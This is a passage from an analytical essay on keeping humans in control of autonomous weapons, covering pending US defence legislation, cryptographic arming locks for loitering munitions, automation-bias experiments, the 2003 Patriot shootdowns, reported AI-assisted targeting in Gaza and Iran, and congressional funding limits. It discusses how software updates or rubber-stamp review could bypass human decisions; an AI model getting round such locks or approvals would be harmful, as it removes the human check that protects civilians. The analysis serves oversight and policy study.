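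A true human-decision rule could simply forbid the armed forces to attack any target that an authorised person had not individually selected, except in missile defence. Such a rule would prohibit the autonomous version of the radar mission, and the president's lawyers would probably object that it interfered with his power as commander in chief. The sponsors may have chosen weaker language to attract votes, or because they do not want to ban weapons like the Harpy.

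### The fiscal 2027 defence act

The House committee approved its NDAA late on 4 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive the next day, which made the committee's instruction to update it partly redundant. The Arms Control Association considered the prospects of the Senate committee's more detailed rules uncertain.

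The November elections made the timetable harder because Democrats won control of both chambers from January 2027, and Republicans wanted to settle their priorities before handing over. According to Legal 500, the largest disagreement was over total defence spending, followed by the war with Iran, so human control of weapons was not among the main obstacles. Defense Daily reported in mid-November that Senator Tim Kaine, a senior Democrat on the Senate committee, expected the NDAA and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time". He linked the outcome of both to the size of the budget increase the administration had requested.

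Congress also faced an 11 December deadline to avoid a government shutdown, with few working days left to finish either bill, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request*. No final NDAA seems to have appeared by the start of December, and it is too early to tell which provisions on human control will be in the final bill. An order to update the directive may have the best chance, since it is in the House bill and matches what the president has already told the Pentagon to do. The Senate's standard of judgment and responsibility should also be fairly easy to accept, because it largely repeats existing policy.

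If the House and Senate do not agree on the NDAA before the new Congress meets in January, it will lapse along with the HALO Act and H.R. 9729, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills. Schiff and Beyer would then belong to the majority party, but Trump could still veto a bill that restricted how commanders use autonomous weapons.

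## Building weapons that need a human decision to fire

A law that requires a human decision depends on people obeying it, unless engineers build the requirement into the weapon. The United States began building it into nuclear weapons in the 1960s, using coded locks that keep a weapon inert until somebody enters the right number. Engineers could put similar locks on loitering munitions, but locking the warhead would not be enough for a munition that searches for its own targets.

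### Nuclear locks and the two-person rule

By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with NATO forces across Europe. Visiting inspectors found allied aircraft on alert with usable American bombs aboard and a single young American sentry on guard. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy ordered locks for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use it. Officials called the locks permissive links, and later permissive action links.

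Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four things such a lock might do. It could stop a deranged individual, meet the legal and political requirements for American control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis, or make a stolen weapon useless. Wiesner expected the available equipment to be "probably decisive" against a deranged individual and to deter unauthorised troops. He did not think this equipment could fully protect a stolen weapon, which would need to destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

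The plan gave longer-range missiles and most bombs an electromechanical lock that kept the weapon from working until it received a preset number. Some older bombs got a combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. Later locks also disabled the weapon after too many wrong entries. The programme would cost about $23 million, and Kennedy had to ask Congress for a supplementary appropriation.

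The lock enforced whatever rule the people with the codes had chosen, because any level of command could hold them. If a distant headquarters held the codes, troops could not use the weapon until a message arrived, but if the American officer guarding the weapon held them, it was as ready as it had been without a lock. Wiesner presented this flexibility as an advantage, because commanders could release the codes in an emergency and "revert to the state of readiness and control that exists today".

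The Joint Chiefs of Staff had objected that no single device could make weapons both safer and more ready for use. The armed forces later accepted locks, partly because locks let them disperse weapons in a crisis without losing control of them. Submarines went without such locks for decades, in part because headquarters could not count on being able to contact the crews. The crews relied instead on procedures that required many people.

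The two-person rule guards against misuse by someone with legitimate access. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* gives its purpose as ensuring that "no lone individual has unrestricted access" to a nuclear explosive. In a Minuteman missile silo, two officers compare the code in a launch order with a sealed code from a safe. The safe has two locks, and each officer can open only one. They then turn two keys that, according to President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, are too far apart for one person to turn together. Two officers could conspire to defeat this arrangement, but a coded lock would still stop them if somebody else held the code.

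President and the Bomb reproduces a government description of these locks as supplements to administrative controls. Unlocking a weapon makes it usable but does not check its target, because people choose nuclear targets separately. A munition that finds its own radar targets needs a lock that also depends on the target.

### Locks for conventional weapons

Engineers could tie each approval to one engagement with a digital signature. When a munition found a radar, it would send the operator the radar's position and signal. If she approved, her terminal would use a secret key to sign a message containing the munition's number, the radar's details, a serial number for the approval and an expiry time. The munition would carry a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them, so an enemy who captured one munition could not use it to approve attacks by the others. Before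 arming, the munition would check that the signature was genuine, the serial number was new, the approval had not expired and the radar matched the description. If any check failed, the warhead would stay unarmed and the munition would keep circling.

This would prevent an operator from releasing all twenty munitions with one code at launch. However, while the munition can verify a signature exactly, it can only estimate whether a radar matches the one in the message. If the message allowed for an error of 200 metres, the munition might attack another radar of the same model parked nearby. A valid signature also proves only that somebody used the key, not that they studied the target.

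Limits on time, area and target type would work without an operator. Before launch, the battalion commander would load the corners of the permitted area, an end time and the permitted radar frequencies. The targeting software would have to be able to read these limits but not change them. Blycha and colleagues propose putting such limits, based on the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan, on dedicated hardware inside the weapon. The hardware could compare the munition's position, clock and seeker readings with the limits before every dive. If any of these fell outside the limits, it would keep the warhead unarmed. When time ran out, the munition would land or destroy itself in a safe place.

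Area limits reduce a munition's effectiveness more when jamming also blocks satellite navigation. Suppose the munition's own instruments then drift by a kilometre an hour. After an hour, it would have to stay a kilometre from every edge of the box to guarantee that it remained inside, which leaves 64 of the 100 square kilometres to search. After two hours, it could search only 36. Without that margin it would find more radars, but it might cross the boundary without detecting the error.

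*Humanitarian Algorithms* (Musandu, 2014) suggests a lock whose key would be the target's own characteristics. The weapon could fire only after verifying that an attack complied with the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If software could verify this, the lock might restrict the weapon to permitted targets, but it would open without a human decision.

AI decision support needs a barrier between advice and action. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose that an AI model output structured recommendations, never executable commands. Separate, state-owned software would check these against the state's policies and pass them to a human reviewer. No attack could follow without a designated person's approval, and ambiguous or high-consequence cases would go to someone more senior. Wei and Shu ran no experiments and keep the mechanisms behind their design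 secret, so outsiders cannot test it. The design suits a system like Maven better than a munition, whose software has to issue commands to steer. The arming circuit is the easiest part of a munition to isolate.

An abort link lets the operator order the munition to stop. The munition has to check the signature on this order too, or an enemy could call off the whole attack by imitating the operator. The munition would disarm and turn away only if the order was genuine. An ordinary munition that never received the order would continue its attack.

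Engineers can reverse this by making the munition stop its attack unless it receives a new permit every few minutes. Blycha and colleagues say that their hardware would let a revocation take effect where communications are cut off. That seems right for a revocation that arrived before the jamming started, but a later one could not reach the hardware. A permit that expires avoids this problem because the munition stops without needing a message. If permits lasted five minutes, a convoy travelling at 30 kilometres an hour could cover only 2.5 kilometres between the last contact and when the munition stopped.

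Finally, a weapon can record its sensor readings, software version, the limits in force and any human approvals for later review. It could check that it had stored each entry intact, and stay unarmed if it had not. But a loitering munition destroys its memory when it hits the target, so it would have to transmit the record before then. If jamming blocked the transmission, investigators might have only the orders that the launch team saved, which would show what the commander allowed but not what the seeker detected.

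### The radar mission under jamming

Suppose jamming cuts every link an hour into the two-hour mission. The operator has approved attacks on three radars, but the munitions have not yet reached them. During the second hour, four more enemy radars switch on, including the one beside the farmhouse. A civilian airfield radar that the commander's staff overlooked also switches on, and it transmits in the permitted frequency range. The table assumes that every attack succeeds and that navigation still works.

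| Default when the link fails | Enemy radars hit | Enemy radars missed | Cost in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 0 | 7 | None, but the enemy can stop the mission with a jammer |
| Engage only targets already chosen | 3 | 4 | The operator cannot withdraw an approval if civilians arrive |
| Continue alone | 7 | 0 | Software chooses five targets, including the farmhouse radar and the civilian one |

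If the munitions hold fire when jammed, human control is fully preserved, but the enemy can stop the attack by jamming. The twenty munitions would accomplish nothing, and seven radars would remain to guide missiles at American aircraft. Letting the munitions continue alone would prevent jamming from stopping the attack, but the commander's preparation would then be the only protection for anyone near a radar.

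Attacking only the three approved radars seems the best default for this mission because a person has chosen every target. But those approvals become less reliable with time. If the evacuees' buses stopped beside an approved radar after the link failed, the operator could not stop the attack. Having each approval expire after ten minutes would reduce this risk, but the munitions could not attack any radar they didn't reach in that time.

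American policy used to require something close to this default. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive said that if communications failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version omits this rule. The department may have considered it redundant, since a weapon that chose new targets would no longer be semi-autonomous and would need senior review. But an explicit rule gives engineers something definite to test, and the HALO Act would put a version of this one into law.

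### The case against approval at the moment of firing

Some weapons could not do their job if a human had to approve each shot. Suppose twenty missiles approach a ship within one minute, and an operator needs ten seconds to assess each one. She could approve only six interceptions in that time. Four operators could in theory cover all twenty, but none of them could pause to question the system's information. Representative Beyer's H.R. 9729 exempts missile defence for this reason. In the Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed*, Eric Wesley, a retired Army lieutenant general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, argue from this exemption that once Congress accepts that some threats are too fast for individual approval, it only has to decide which missions require such approval.

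A second argument concerns jamming and applies directly to the radar mission. An enemy will jam hardest where American weapons are doing the most damage, so a force that needs a link for every attack would lose the use of its munitions when it most needed them. The link can also endanger the operator, because her transmissions may reveal her position to enemy artillery.

Delay can also lead to deaths. While an operator waits for a clear picture, the radar may guide a missile at an aircraft with two people aboard. A radar in an empty field may be next to a village fifteen minutes later, so a quick attack could be safer for civilians than a careful one. Wesley and Poynton warn that a rigid rule requiring real-time approval could increase civilian deaths, though they do not cite a case in which delay had that effect.

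They also doubt that the final approval is worth much. They describe an operator who has been awake for 18 hours and has seconds to confirm a target that software has already found, tracked and classified. They write that her click may become "a ritual". As evidence that machines can do better, they cite John Murray, a retired general who led Army Futures Command. Murray recalled that the Army could consider a tank gunner ready for battle after he correctly identified 80% of the vehicles on a set of flash cards, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8% on recognition tasks.

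Those figures come from different tests, and comparing them is a poor guide to performance in battle, where an enemy uses decoys and camouflage. If software examined a thousand civilian lorries and wrongly classified 1.2% of them as military, it would mark twelve as targets. Recognising a vehicle also does not show whether there are buses beside it. If all twenty munitions run the same software, they may all make the same mistake, whereas twenty tired gunners would probably make different ones.

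Wesley and Poynton acknowledge that machines can fail "opaquely and at scale". Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and three airmen died. The Defense Science Board later traced these losses to several causes, including the software, the displays and the operators' trust in the system. The incidents slightly weaken the argument from speed, because that argument is strongest for air defence.

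### Earlier approval over narrower bounds

The usual answer is to have people make the decision earlier. Wesley and Poynton would have commanders approve the mission and the class of target, limit the area and duration, and set how confident the software must be before it attacks. They would require more direct human review in populated areas and when a weapon targets people. They would forbid autonomous nuclear launch.

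For the radar mission, the commander might let the munitions continue without an operator for twenty minutes after the link failed, but only in one empty quarter of the box. She could limit them to four attacks there, and to two radar models that her staff had confirmed were military. Elsewhere, they would attack only radars that an operator had already approved.

These bounds would make her predictions much easier. The original order covered 100 square kilometres for 120 minutes, and the new one allows independent attacks over 25 square kilometres for 20 minutes. If area multiplied by time roughly measures how much could go wrong unseen, the new order allows about one twenty-fourth as much. Her staff would need to watch for convoys within 10 kilometres of the quarter instead of 60.

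She would miss some targets as a result. If two of the four late radars were outside the quarter, they would survive. But if the farmhouse and the airfield were also outside it, they would be safe from independent attacks. The restriction is worthwhile if her staff know the quarter well, but not if they chose it from an old map.

But earlier approval does not meet the central requirement of the human-decision rule, because software would still choose which radar to attack within the quarter. The commander would satisfy only a responsibility rule. Anyone who believes that a person must choose each target should reject this compromise, except perhaps for missile defence, and accept that some enemy radars will survive because of jamming.

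The compromise also falls short of Wesley and Poynton's own standard that commanders should remain able to supervise and terminate an operation. Nobody can do either once jamming has cut the link, and a short expiry time is the nearest substitute.

### Who can change the lock

Wiesner's observation about the codes applies to loitering munitions too, because whoever holds the signing keys can issue approvals. Software updates can also bypass the lock. One update could make every munition accept any radar of a given type instead of one particular radar, and the operator's screen might not show the change.

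Existing safeguards mostly protect against outsiders and mistakes. The June memorandum bars every entity, "commercial or otherwise", from making unapproved changes to military AI, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The Department of Defense directive calls for protection against tampering and tests after software changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires a human to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, as reported in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

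In each case, though, the approval can come from within the executive branch. A defense secretary who wanted to remove a lock could order the update and have subordinates approve it. Wei and Shu would give the state power to choose, freeze and roll back versions of a supplier's model. That would stop a company from changing the rule but make it easier for the government to do so.

A lock can protect a legal limit only if no single authority controls both the keys and the updates. Engineers could apply the two-person rule to institutions by making munitions reject any update not signed by both the Army and an office outside its chain of command. Both might still answer to the president, so Congress would have to protect the outside office's independence by law, or require notice before a change to the lock took effect.

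## Whether the human in charge really decides

A lock can stop a munition from attacking until an operator approves, but it cannot ensure that she examines the target first. If she approves whatever the software flags, the requirement for a human decision is formally met, but the software in effect selects the targets. This can happen with semi-autonomous munitions and with decision-support systems such as Maven, because both leave the choice to a person. Autonomous weapons are a separate case because nobody reviews their individual targets.

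Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation, for example by approving an attack on an airfield radar that the software has labelled as military. In an error of omission, a person misses something, such as the evacuees' buses that a radar seeker cannot detect, because the machine raised no alert. The paper also cites earlier research in which people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. More accurate software may therefore make the remaining mistakes harder to catch.

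### The time available for review

Suppose each of the battalion commander's twenty munitions flags one candidate target every two minutes, and a reviewer needs thirty seconds to assess each one. Together the munitions flag ten candidates a minute and each reviewer can assess two, so five reviewers must work without pause. The table shows what happens as the number of munitions grows.

| Munitions | Candidates per minute | Reviewers needed at 30 seconds each | Time per candidate with five reviewers |
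|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 5 | 30 seconds |
| 50 | 25 | 13 | 12 seconds |
| 100 | 50 | 25 | 6 seconds |
| 200 | 100 | 50 | 3 seconds |

Three seconds is hardly enough to read a set of coordinates, let alone compare them with a drone's video. If the five reviewers spent thirty seconds on each candidate, they would get through only ten of the hundred that arrive each minute. After ten minutes, 900 would be waiting, and the next to arrive would wait an hour and a half.

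Five reviewers are probably too few even for twenty munitions, because candidate targets do not arrive evenly and a team with no spare time cannot catch up after a busy minute. If each person spent a fifth of the time resting or consulting other sources, the team would need seven people. However, several munitions may flag the same radar, and software could merge the duplicates. That would greatly reduce the work, but the reviewers would then depend on the software to identify which signals came from the same radar.

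The number of mistakes grows with the number of candidates. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) reports a virtual-reality experiment in which people judged possible targets seen from a simulated drone. In one condition, the AI's target cues were programmed to be 78% reliable. At that rate, reviewers would see about two wrong candidates a minute from twenty munitions and 22 a minute from 200. A real seeker might do much better or worse.

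### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

When American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, people decided to fire in both cases. The Patriot's software tracks objects by radar and classifies them as aircraft or types of missile. On 22 March 2003 it classified a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew sent an electronic identification query and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

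The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the Patriot crew had waited. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms. The inquiry also found faults unrelated to trust. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than only those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without warning the aircrew. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the operators could not see the wider picture of friendly aircraft.

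US Central Command, which ran the war, emphasised the failed identification equipment. It concluded that the crew had fired in what they saw as self-defence and had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Eleven days after the Tornado's loss, a battery near Karbala mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also identified the jet as a missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that these reports made the operators "increasingly confident". The command centre ordered two missiles fired, and the pilot died. The same software flaw probably misled all three groups, in which case their agreement was weak evidence that the jet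 was a missile.

American crews made eleven Patriot engagements in the invasion, and two of them, or 18%, hit allied aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), by John Hawley of the Army Research Laboratory, reports that tests had already exposed the software's tendency to misclassify what it tracked, but operator training never covered the problem. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, since they largely did what the Army had taught them. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had let some of the skills needed to follow other air traffic decline.

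The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that real targets were rare. Patriot crews engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the software had raised a false alarm on one sortie in 10,000, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would have been wrong. The board thought the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but not the crowded skies over Iraq, and it recommended giving operators more control.

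The shootdowns are stronger evidence than any laboratory study that a trained person's approval can add little protection. They are less clear as examples of automation bias, at least in the Tornado case, because the crew that fired had little evidence against the software's classification and the aircraft's failure to answer seemed to support it. The crew needed better information and more time as well as more scepticism.

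### Experiments on human review

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the shape of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, each participant judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, the participant then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change the answer. The researchers randomly chose whether each recommendation was right or wrong.

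Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The survey also dates from 2022, before most people had used an AI chatbot.

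Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the rounds where they could verify the answer themselves, and civilians did so in 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When the researchers considered only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed the advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

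The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible, but the researchers had assigned the description at random, so it did not indicate whether the advice was right. An army that exaggerated how well it had tested its software could mislead even careful officers.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two simulations of such decisions in which random AI feedback reduced participants' accuracy by about 20%. Participants were less willing to change their minds about someone they had identified as a civilian ally than about someone they had identified as an enemy. This suggests that people may resist bad advice more when following it would mean killing a civilian.

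These rates are hard to apply to trained crews. The young civilians in the aircraft experiment got only 52% of the practice rounds right, with no time limit. That is little better than chance, so they had little to lose by deferring to a machine. The cadets scored 77%, but they were students completing a twelve-minute survey for a little course credit, with no lives at stake. They also gave their own answer before seeing any advice. A munition's operator would see the software's label first, which might make her more likely to accept it.

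In research on other kinds of work, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real jobs. This suggests that civilian samples overstate the problem.

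But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with help from a supposed AI. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which built their trust. When later suggestions were wrong, very experienced readers rated 45.5% of mammograms correctly, down from 82.3%, and inexperienced readers rated 19.8% correctly, down from 79.7%. Experts can evidently be badly misled on a familiar task. An armed force would have to test its own crews on its own software at a realistic pace.

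### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

The systems at issue in both wars are decision-support tools, not autonomous weapons. In Gaza, Israel has used two, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants. The Israeli military has said that its systems are tools for analysts and has denied using AI to identify militants. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published a contrary account from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, one of whom described spending about twenty seconds on each person Lavender had marked.

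Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin of The Washington Post, think the claim that reviewers had only seconds to decide is probably inaccurate. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that human commanders had accepted. The Israeli military does not appear to have published review times, which could settle how long reviewers had.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, the main decision in Gaza was made before any reviewer looked at a name. If a commander accepts every recommendation with a 90% confidence score, and the scores are accurate, about ten in every hundred will be wrong. A reviewer who followed that policy would not be showing automation bias, because a human set it, but she would have little left to decide.

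Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which builds Maven, made one of the few on-the-record statements about AI use in the 2026 war with Iran. He said in March that his company was still using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, although the Pentagon planned to phase it out. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) cites his statement along with NBC and CBS reports, based on unnamed sources, that the military was using Claude in its attacks on Iran. Karp's statement supports part of those reports, but it does not establish that Claude chose or recommended any particular target.

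Kahn and colleagues cite a report by Bloomberg's Katrina Manson that Central Command used Maven extensively to bring information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026) cites a New Yorker report that a person needed four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it. The number of clicks is a poor guide to the quality of the decision, because an officer could spend two seconds or an hour between them.

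An attack on a school near an Iranian military base killed 175 people, most of them girls, and led to speculation that Claude had been involved. Kevin Baker, a technology scholar, argued in The Guardian that Maven had relied on old information. The school had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016, and he believes nobody had updated the database. His account is a newspaper argument, not the finding of an inquiry. If he is right, a reviewer who checked the recommendation against the same database would have missed the mistake. She would have needed a separate source, such as a recent photograph, to find it.

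### Training, staffing and independent checks

People also make serious mistakes by ignoring machines. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Removing the software would not guarantee better decisions, so it is more useful to compare crews with different training, staffing and information.

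Training can worsen or reduce automation bias, depending on what it teaches. The Army taught Patriot crews to trust their system, whereas West Point teaches cadets about the limits of AI. Kahn and colleagues suspect that this education explains why the cadets had a lower error rate than the civilians. They cannot prove it, because the cadets also differed from the civilians in other ways and took the survey three years later.

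Warning people that an AI can make mistakes seems to help little while its advice is on the screen. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment on classifying cells. When the AI was wrong, participants who had been warned made errors on 32% of cases, compared with 35% for those who had not. People working without AI made errors on only 4% of the same cases. The warning helped more in a later phase, when the error rates were 15% with a warning and 24% without. The Defense Science Board recommended more demanding training for Patriot crews, including confusing scenarios with events they had not been told to expect.

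More reviewers would also help, and automation could still reduce the total number of staff. Kahn and colleagues report that a team of twenty using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An army that saved a similar number of staff could easily supply the fifty reviewers that 200 munitions would require.

A second reviewer helps most if she uses different information from the first. If each reviewer accepts 8.3% of wrong recommendations, the rate estimated for the cadets, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only about 0.7%. If they look at the same misleading display, the rate could stay close to 8.3%, and the second reviewer would catch few additional errors. This is the best argument for a check against non-AI data, which H.R. 9729 would require for five years. The data would also have to be recent,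 because the outdated database in Baker's account might have passed as non-AI data.

### What a legislature could measure

A legislature cannot observe an operator's judgment, but it can require the armed forces to record how long she spends on each target. The average could hide rushed approvals, because a team might spend ten minutes on each of a few easy targets and three seconds on each of the rest. A committee would learn more from the share of approvals that took less than, say, ten seconds. Long reviews don't guarantee good judgment either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants facing higher stakes took longer to decide but tended to defer more to wrong AI advice, although that result was a trend, not a firm finding.

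The rejection rate is the share of the software's recommendations that reviewers turn down. A rate near zero might mean that reviewers approve whatever it recommends or that the software is excellent. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which fifty are wrong, and the reviewers reject fifty. The rejection rate is 5% whether they caught every mistake or rejected fifty genuine targets. To tell the difference, the armed forces could plant known false targets in exercises and report how many the reviewers caught and how many genuine targets they rejected.

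The staffing ratio is the easiest of these figures to verify. In the radar mission, one reviewer for every four munitions has thirty seconds per candidate, and one for every forty has three seconds. A committee should ask for the ratio during the busiest ten minutes, because a full-day average would include hours when nothing happened. It should also ask for the number of candidates, because four munitions over a city may flag far more candidates than forty munitions over a desert.

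The armed forces would have good reason to keep some of these figures secret, because an enemy who knew how many candidate targets a team could handle might switch on enough decoys to overwhelm it. They could still give the figures to the defence committees in a classified report. The report would cover decision support and semi-autonomous weapons. With an autonomous weapon, no human reviews each target before the attack, so there would be no review times to report. The committees would instead have to examine the area, duration and target types that commanders approved before launch.

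## Time limits on military money

If a defence committee disliked its figures on review times, it could hold hearings, but the Pentagon could keep buying the weapons. Congress would usually have to use its control over funding to stop the purchases. How hard this is depends largely on when the funding expires.

### Expiry and cancellation

Federal money is available for one year unless Congress specifies otherwise, according to GAO's *Availability of Appropriations* (2004), a chapter of the audit agency's manual on spending law. Congress can allow several years or set no time limit. Once the money expires, the agency that received it has five years to pay for what it has already ordered. GAO describes these limits as "one of the primary means of congressional control".

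Suppose Congress appropriates $900 million for loitering munitions and makes it available for three years. Voters then elect a new Congress that wants to end the programme. By the time the new Congress meets, the Army has committed 60% of the money, or $540 million, which leaves $360 million. If each munition costs $150,000, the remainder would buy 2,400, enough for 120 missions like the battalion commander's.

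If the money had expired as the new Congress arrived, the Army could not sign more contracts until both chambers voted for new funds. A majority of the House, 218 members, could end the purchases by refusing to approve those funds. Because the money has not expired, Congress has to pass a law cancelling the $360 million, and the president can veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so 34 of the 100 senators could keep the money available. In *The Army Clause*, published by Just Security, Scott Levy and Kevin McNellis base their case for short-term funding on this difference.

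Refusing to provide more money would not affect the $360 million. GAO describes a case in which Congress gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) money for aircraft, with no time limit on spending it, then explicitly rejected a request for more the next year. The comptroller general, who heads GAO, ruled that the FAA could still spend what it already had. The Army would also have good reason to commit the $360 million quickly while Congress debated whether to cancel it.

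If the remaining money expired or were cancelled, the contracts worth $540 million would stand, so 3,600 munitions would still arrive. A time limit therefore works best early in a programme, before the Army has ordered much.

The president may also have ways to stop spending without a new law. *Appropriations Presidentialism* (Lawrence, Pasachoff and Price, 2025) describes the executive branch's claims since the start of Trump's second term that it can delay or cancel spending by itself. In 2025 the White House held back $5 billion in foreign aid until the money expired on 30 September, according to Roll Call's *Trump’s military pay move puts Congress in the back seat on spending* (2025). This tactic lets a president block spending that Congress has approved, but it doesn't help Congress cancel munitions the president wants to buy.

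### Where the Two-Year Clause came from

The Constitution lets Congress "raise and support Armies" but bars any appropriation for that purpose "for a longer Term than two Years". This rule, the Two-Year Clause, grew out of a long English quarrel over who controlled the army. Oliver Cromwell used his troops to abolish Parliament, and James II later kept a peacetime army in camps around England, including one near London. After James fell, the Bill of Rights of 1689 prohibited a standing army (a permanent force kept in peacetime) without Parliament's consent.

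Parliament consented to an army one year at a time through the Mutiny Acts, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Armies Clause* explains. An essay posted by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces describes the legal fiction that each act authorised a temporary army for a single year.

Americans had their own grievances against the British army. Britain kept troops in the colonies after 1763, and in 1770 soldiers in Boston shot into a crowd and killed several people. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 1* (2024) traces the complaint about standing armies in the Declaration of Independence to this experience. But the new country also learned the danger of having almost no army when the national government could not protect its own arsenal during Shays's Rebellion, an uprising in Massachusetts in 1786.

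At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts proposed capping the peacetime army at two or three thousand soldiers. The delegates rejected the cap and turned to limits on army funding. Charles Pinckney of South Carolina suggested a one-year limit, as in England, but a committee recommended two years. Gerry said he "could not conceive a reason" for the longer period, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 2* (2024).

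Roger Sherman of Connecticut gave Gerry two reasons for allowing two-year appropriations. House elections were two years apart, and Congress might not be in session when a one-year appropriation ran out. Sherman also pointed out that the clause permitted two-year appropriations but didn't require them, according to an older Heritage Foundation essay, *Army Clause*. Gerry was one of three delegates who stayed to the end of the Constitutional Convention but refused to sign the Constitution, and all three complained about the lack of checks on standing armies.

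How the funding period lines up with elections still matters. Three-year money that becomes available on 1 October 2026 lasts until 30 September 2029, after the Congress that sits from January 2027 to January 2029 has ended. Two-year money from the same date expires in September 2028, while that Congress is still sitting.

Alexander Hamilton defended the clause in *The Federalist*, a series of essays urging the states to ratify the Constitution. He argued that Congress would have to decide "once at least in every two years" whether to keep an army, in a formal vote that constituents could see. Even legislators who trusted the president completely could not give him permanent funds.

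An opponent of the Constitution who wrote as "Federal Farmer" predicted that once Congress had raised an army, it would go on paying for it indefinitely. He was largely right, because the United States has kept a large peacetime force since the early Cold War. But having to vote on the funding gives Congress a chance to bargain over how the president uses that force, even if nobody expects it to disband the army.

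The framers set no such limit for the navy. James Madison argued that foreign threats would come mainly by sea, and that a navy could never be turned "by a perfidious government against our liberties". Warships could bombard a port but not occupy inland towns or search people's houses.

### The opinions of 1904 and 1948

Early Congresses funded the army a year at a time and put pay, cannon, clothing and horses in the same act. The executive branch's narrower view of the clause began in 1904, when officials asked whether the government could agree to pay patent royalties on guns and other equipment if the payments might continue for more than two years.

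Solicitor General Henry Hoyt concluded that it could. He read the clause as covering only money to raise and support armies "in the strict sense of the word 'support'", not money to "arm, equip, and render effective" an army that Congress had already raised, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 3* (2024).

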